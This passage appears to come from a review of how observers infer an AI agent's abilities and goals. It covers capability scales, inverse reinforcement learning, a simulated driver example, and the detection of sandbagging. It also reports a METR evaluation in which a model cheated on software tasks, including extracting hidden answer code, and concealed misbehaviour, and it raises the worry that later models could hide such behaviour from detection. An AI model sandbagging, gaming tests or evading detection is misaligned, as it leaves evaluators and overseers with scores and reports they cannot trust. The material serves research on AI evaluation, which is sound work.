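Some scales also rest on little evidence. The social cognition group, for example, had only about 300 questions to fit the curve. The fit for every scale includes an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5, which the strongest models reach on some scales, therefore depend partly on that point and on the shape of the curve.

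GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with those that five people reached by consensus, on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. This is evidence that the rubrics are clear, but people and GPT-4o could agree on a question's demands and both overlook something that makes it hard for a particular model, such as the colour of the screens in the object-permanence tasks. All these estimates also assume that the system is trying to succeed, since a model that failed on purpose would get a low score even if it had the ability.

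Later work uses the scales in other ways. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark, which makes testing cheaper. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities (what a system tends to do) as well as what it can do.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares the ability profiles of language models with the demands of jobs. A parameter sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses, so the observer doesn't have to choose between multiplying abilities and adding them. But the profiles describe language models on their own, while companies increasingly use these models inside agents with external memory, planning programs and tools. A calculator can make up for weak arithmetic, and a search engine for missing knowledge. To profile such an agent, the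 observer would have to test it with its tools and retest it whenever its developers changed them.

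## Telling inability from disuse, error and concealment

The ability estimates in the previous section assume the agent is trying to succeed. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't assume this, but it only detects abilities the agent uses. With either method, an agent's failure to show an ability has several possible explanations. The table lists seven for a simulated driver who doesn't slow down for obstacles.

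| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would set it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | The driver can't detect obstacles | It would earn more by slowing down, but still doesn't after long training |
| Useless here | The car is too slow for collisions to matter | It slows down for obstacles after relearning with a higher top speed |
| Not learned | It has rarely met an obstacle | It starts slowing down after more training on the same roads |
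| Misapplied | It misreads its sensor and speeds up | Its speed changes when the observer adds an obstacle, but in the wrong direction |
| Unwanted | It doesn't mind collisions | It slows down once a collision costs it something it values |
| Withheld | It gains if the observer underrates it | It slows down when it doesn't recognise a test |
| Missing from the observer's list | It steers around obstacles, and the observer only records speed | It has fewer collisions than its recorded behaviour would allow |

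The same evidence can fit more than one explanation. A driver that slows down once collisions carry a larger penalty may not have minded them before, or may have been hiding its skill until the penalty outweighed the benefit of hiding it. Timing can help show whether the driver had the skill before the change. It did if it slows down at the first obstacle afterward, but it was probably still learning if it improves over hundreds of runs.

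A misapplied ability is easy to miss in a test score. It is harder to miss with the likelihood-ratio test, which detects any response to obstacles, even an unhelpful one. A driver that speeds up in response to obstacles has a nonzero weight on them, so the observer will conclude that it perceives them.

### What a known reward adds

A known reward can provide evidence of inability without any change to the environment. If an agent has finished learning but would still gain from a change in some parameter, it doesn't control that parameter. This is an inference from the set-up of Metelli and colleagues, not one of their results.

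Suppose the driver meets stretches of road one at a time, and half of them contain an obstacle (x = 1). It chooses its speed in metres per second as follows:

speed = θ₁ + θ₂x + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best speed is 20 on a clear stretch and 10 on a stretch with an obstacle, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the best speed. The expected return is then

J(θ₁, θ₂) = −½(θ₁ − 20)² − ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 10)² − 1

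A driver who can respond to obstacles chooses θ₁ = 20 and θ₂ = −10, for a return of −1. A driver who can't respond has θ₂ = 0. Its best choice is to drive at 15 everywhere, for a return of −26. At that policy, the slopes of the return are

∂J/∂θ₁ = (20 − θ₁) + (10 − θ₁ − θ₂) = 5 − 5 = 0

∂J/∂θ₂ = 10 − θ₁ − θ₂ = −5

The driver has chosen the best general speed, θ₁, but left θ₂ at zero even though it would gain from a negative value. The observer can therefore conclude that the driver doesn't control θ₂.

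On a road where the best speed is always 20, both kinds of driver choose θ₁ = 20 and θ₂ = 0, and both slopes are zero. The observer then learns nothing about θ₂. One environment can therefore give three results:

| Fitted weight | Slope of the return | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly nonzero | Any | The agent controls the parameter |
| Near zero | Clearly nonzero | The agent doesn't control it |
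| Near zero | Near zero | Undecided, so try another environment |

The observer doesn't need a simulator to estimate the slope, because the driver's random variations in speed act as small experiments. If rewards were higher whenever the driver happened to go slower than usual past an obstacle, slowing down would pay. In this example, the slope in θ₂ is the average of

(reward − average reward) · (speed − usual speed) · x

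After 100 stretches, the standard error of this average is about 1.1, so a slope of −5 is easy to distinguish from zero.

### What the inference assumes

The argument only works under these assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward that the driver is maximising, including any cost of effort. A driver who hates braking may keep θ₂ at zero by choice.
- The driver has stopped improving. It need not have found the best policy of all, because the slope is also zero at a local optimum for every parameter that the driver can adjust.
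- The driver can adjust each parameter it controls separately. If a single control changed θ₁ and θ₂ together, its best setting could leave a slope in both.
- The driver can move the parameter in either direction. A driver who could only speed up for obstacles would also leave θ₂ at zero.

A nonzero slope rules out only the explanation that the ability is useless here. The assumption that the driver has stopped improving rules out unfinished learning, and the assumption about the reward rules out indifference and concealment.

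A driver who has nearly finished learning can still provide good evidence. The observer works out how much the driver would gain by using θ₂ and readjusting θ₁, which the driver is known to control. Here the return would rise from −26 to −1. If the driver controlled θ₂, it would be 25 short of its best return, so an observer who is confident that the driver is within 5 of its best can conclude that it doesn't control θ₂.

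If the observer isn't confident of this, they can keep training the driver and estimate the slope again. A driver who controls θ₂ and learns by gradient steps of size 0.1 would move θ₂ from 0 to −0.5 in the first step, and the slope would shrink as training continued. If the driver can't respond to obstacles, the slope stays at −5. A learning method that explores too little could also leave the slope unchanged, so it's worth checking that the driver can still learn something else.

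The check can also miss an inability. If two sensors always give the same reading and the driver lacks one, it can do as well as possible with the other. The slope is then zero for both sensors, so the observer can't detect that one is missing.

### Environments that reveal the reward

If the observer knows what the driver can do but not what it wants, changes to the environment can reveal the reward instead. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study this problem for an agent that behaves optimally in every environment.

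Some differences between rewards never show in behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the unit doesn't affect which policy is best. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is equally good, so the agent can do anything. Amin and Singh call both cases representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial. They are more concerned with experimental unidentifiability, in which two genuinely different rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments the observer has tried.

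In their example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to cell x. It may value only x, or it may also value cell y a little and pass through y when this doesn't lengthen the route. The observer can find out which by building walls. In one maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y.

This choice also limits how much more the agent can value x. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, x is exactly 11 steps away and y exactly 4, and the agent collects a reward at each step after it arrives. The agent prefers y only if y's reward is more than 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times x's reward. If it still chose x when x was 10 steps away, y's reward would be less than 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, times x's reward.

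An observer who could make any action lead anywhere would need surprisingly few environments. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent choose between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Keep the preferred states and repeat until one is left. Then find the least preferred state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent switches.

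If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, and an agent accepts a 50% chance of the best state, refuses a 25% chance and accepts a 37.5% chance, then it values its current state at between 0.25 and 0.375. The observer can test all the states at once in each environment, so a grid of 100 states takes about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to measure the value of every other state to within 0.01.

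The method can go wrong if the agent has limits that the observer doesn't know about. Suppose the agent can't tell the two states in a pair apart and chooses to stay in both. The observer would infer that the agent likes each state at least as much as the other, and so values them equally, when it may care a great deal which state it is in. An observer who already knew the agent's policy space would avoid such pairs.

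Real observers usually can't redirect every action. For them, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment so that even the least informative response would rule out as many rewards as possible. They tested this on 10 by 10 grids where the observer can only add walls. One cell is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the observer used a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried.

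*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is also about choosing environments in which to watch an expert. It addresses the problem that a reward inferred from one environment can fail when the dynamics change slightly, even with abundant data. Rewards learned from the chosen environments were more robust to such changes than those learned by several other methods.

### When the observer knows neither the goals nor the limits

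It seems natural to hope that enough environments would reveal both what an agent wants and what it can do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy π, and for any reward there is a planner that produces π from that reward.

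Suppose an agent always takes a red box rather than a blue one. At least three descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Always picks red | 0 | 0 |

Further experiments don't distinguish the three descriptions. If the observer charges for the red box and the agent switches to blue when the price exceeds 1, the first description predicts this, and so does the second if the price also counts with the opposite sign. In every environment, the policy with the highest return under R has the lowest return under −R, so an agent that perfectly pursues R behaves exactly like one that perfectly frustrates −R. The third description still fits if its rule is extended to "always picks red unless it costs more than 1".

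Someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf could do badly because of this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy this helper follows, some reward would make the shortfall at least half the largest possible.

Choosing the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. That program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy, because the policy can be computed from the planner and the reward. But "always follow this policy, with zero reward" is hardly longer than the policy itself, so this empty description is among the simplest for any agent. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the reversed description, which adds only two minus signs.

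A sensible description of a person is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since one could be invented in which the sensible description is a single symbol. They assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

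In policy space identification, the counterpart of the empty description is an agent whose policy space contains only the policy it follows. Such an agent is optimal for every reward. Metelli and colleagues exclude these agents, except those with every parameter at zero, by assuming that any parameter an agent can't control is zero. Under this assumption, the agent must control every nonzero parameter. Without it, a nonzero parameter could be part of a policy that the agent was never able to change.

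### How modest assumptions can help

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

For the driver, one such assumption could be that its goals don't depend on the weather. Suppose it avoids obstacles on clear days and hits them in fog. If the observer also assumes that the driver generally acts in its own interest, its behaviour on clear days shows that it wants to avoid collisions. The collisions in fog then suggest a limit on what it can see. The observer can't prove either assumption from behaviour, but both are much weaker than assuming knowledge of the driver's full reward.

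Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker, and her cards lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which keeps her in the hand. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

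If Alice were a program, the observer could read the code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when the chance of winning is high or low. This works only if the parts of the program represent what their labels suggest. With a human brain or a neural network, the observer has to work out what each part represents.

An experiment could also separate these two explanations by letting Alice see Bob's cards. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the example assumes that Alice acts rationally on her estimate, while the theorem allows every conceivable planner, including one that makes her pursue the opposite of what she wants. I think the best reading of the result is that observers should state what they assume about an agent's competence. For most artificial agents, knowledge of how developers built and trained them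 makes many of the stranger planners implausible.

### What it means to have an ability

So far, the driver's abilities have been the parameters it can change. That definition is of little use for a language model with billions of weights. Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

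A model counts as trying to do a task if the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require assuming that the model has intentions. To test this, an observer can change something that matters to the task, which should change the output, and something that doesn't, which should leave the output the same. If a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34, the observer can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, or replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which shouldn't. A model that has just been instructed to answer "57" to everything will fail the first check, because it gave the right answer without adding.

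To evaluate an ability, Harding and Sharadin would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompt wordings. They would discard the answers that don't count as attempts and measure how often the rest succeed. Suppose a model answers 76 of 200 sums correctly and refuses or changes the subject on 120. Its overall score is 38%, but it succeeded in 95% of its 80 attempts.

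The conditions matter because an ability can persist when something prevents its use. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together can't produce such outputs, but the model alone still can. An observer who tests only the filtered product could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model lacks the ability.

This account can fail to detect inability. A driver with no obstacle sensor never changes its speed when an obstacle appears, and neither does a driver that doesn't mind collisions. By the practical test, neither ever tries to slow down for an obstacle, so the observer would discard all their runs. "It succeeds whenever it tries" would then be true of both, but only because there are no attempts to check it against.

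Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that the observer may need to examine its internal states. They also concede that behaviour never fully determines the aim of an output. For the two drivers, a heavier penalty for collisions would be a more direct test, since it would give the indifferent driver a reason to try to avoid them.

### Deliberate underperformance by language models

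A model that deliberately gives wrong answers is harder to deal with than one that refuses, because its answers may look like honest attempts. For example, a pupil who wants to stay in the easier class might add one to every correct sum. The answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the pupil passes the practical test for trying to add. Since every answer is wrong, the observer would conclude that the pupil can't add. Harding and Sharadin's full definition handles this case better, because "giving one more than the sum" explains the answers better than "adding", and nobody can reliably give one more than the sum without being able to add.

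More generally, errors can be evidence of ability. On a test with 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers. The chance of guessing five or fewer correctly is about one in eight million, so an agent with such a score almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A score of 25 is consistent with both ignorance and concealment.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies it using auditing games, in which one team prepares models that may have a hidden trait and another team tries to identify those that do. The first team knows which models are sandbagging, so it can count how many of them the second team misses and how many other models it wrongly flags. Nobody can count these errors for an ordinary model whose real ability is unknown.

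Both the detection rate and the false positive rate matter. Suppose a method catches 80% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If one model in 20 is sandbagging, only about 30% of the models it flags will be sandbagging. An observer who knew only the 80% figure would trust the method far too much.

Some evaluators try to recover hidden abilities without first deciding whether the model is hiding any. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites research in which injecting noise into sandbagging models revealed hidden capabilities. Noise should normally make a model perform worse, so an improvement suggests that something in the model was holding back its performance.

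Another approach is to train the model on a few correct answers. If ten solved problems raise its score on very different problems from 30% to 85%, the model must have had most of the skill already, because it couldn't have learned so much from ten examples. It may have been underperforming on purpose, or it may have misunderstood what sort of answer the test required. To interpret the improvement, the observer would need to know how much honest models gain from the same training.

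The same ambiguity applies to what a model tends to do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found overt cheating and concealment of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected such behaviour and reported incidents to it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

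### Which actions count as using the ability

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much an ability estimate can depend on which actions count. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

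| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an observer scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the observer discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the length at which success falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two.

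Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model can get a passing result by any means. Discarding it is closest to Harding and Sharadin's approach, because a model that extracts the answer wasn't attempting the task the observer had in mind. But here that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

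None of the three shows whether the model could have solved those tasks properly. If it cheated on some that it could have solved, 11.3 hours is too low as an estimate of its software skills. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and on other results that OpenAI shared, it believed that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR states that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

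Cheating of this kind often involves an action that the test's designers didn't mean to make available, so an observer who listed only the intended actions would have an incomplete candidate policy space. The list would also be incomplete if the observer thought the agents were isolated from one another but they could communicate.

An observer who knows the reward can sometimes tell that the list is incomplete. Suppose the observer of the driver has left obstacles off the list and considers only policies with a constant average speed. No such policy can have a return above −26. If the driver's average return over a long record is −6, the driver must be responding to something that the observer hasn't listed. To find out what it is, the observer would still have to change one feature of the road at a time.
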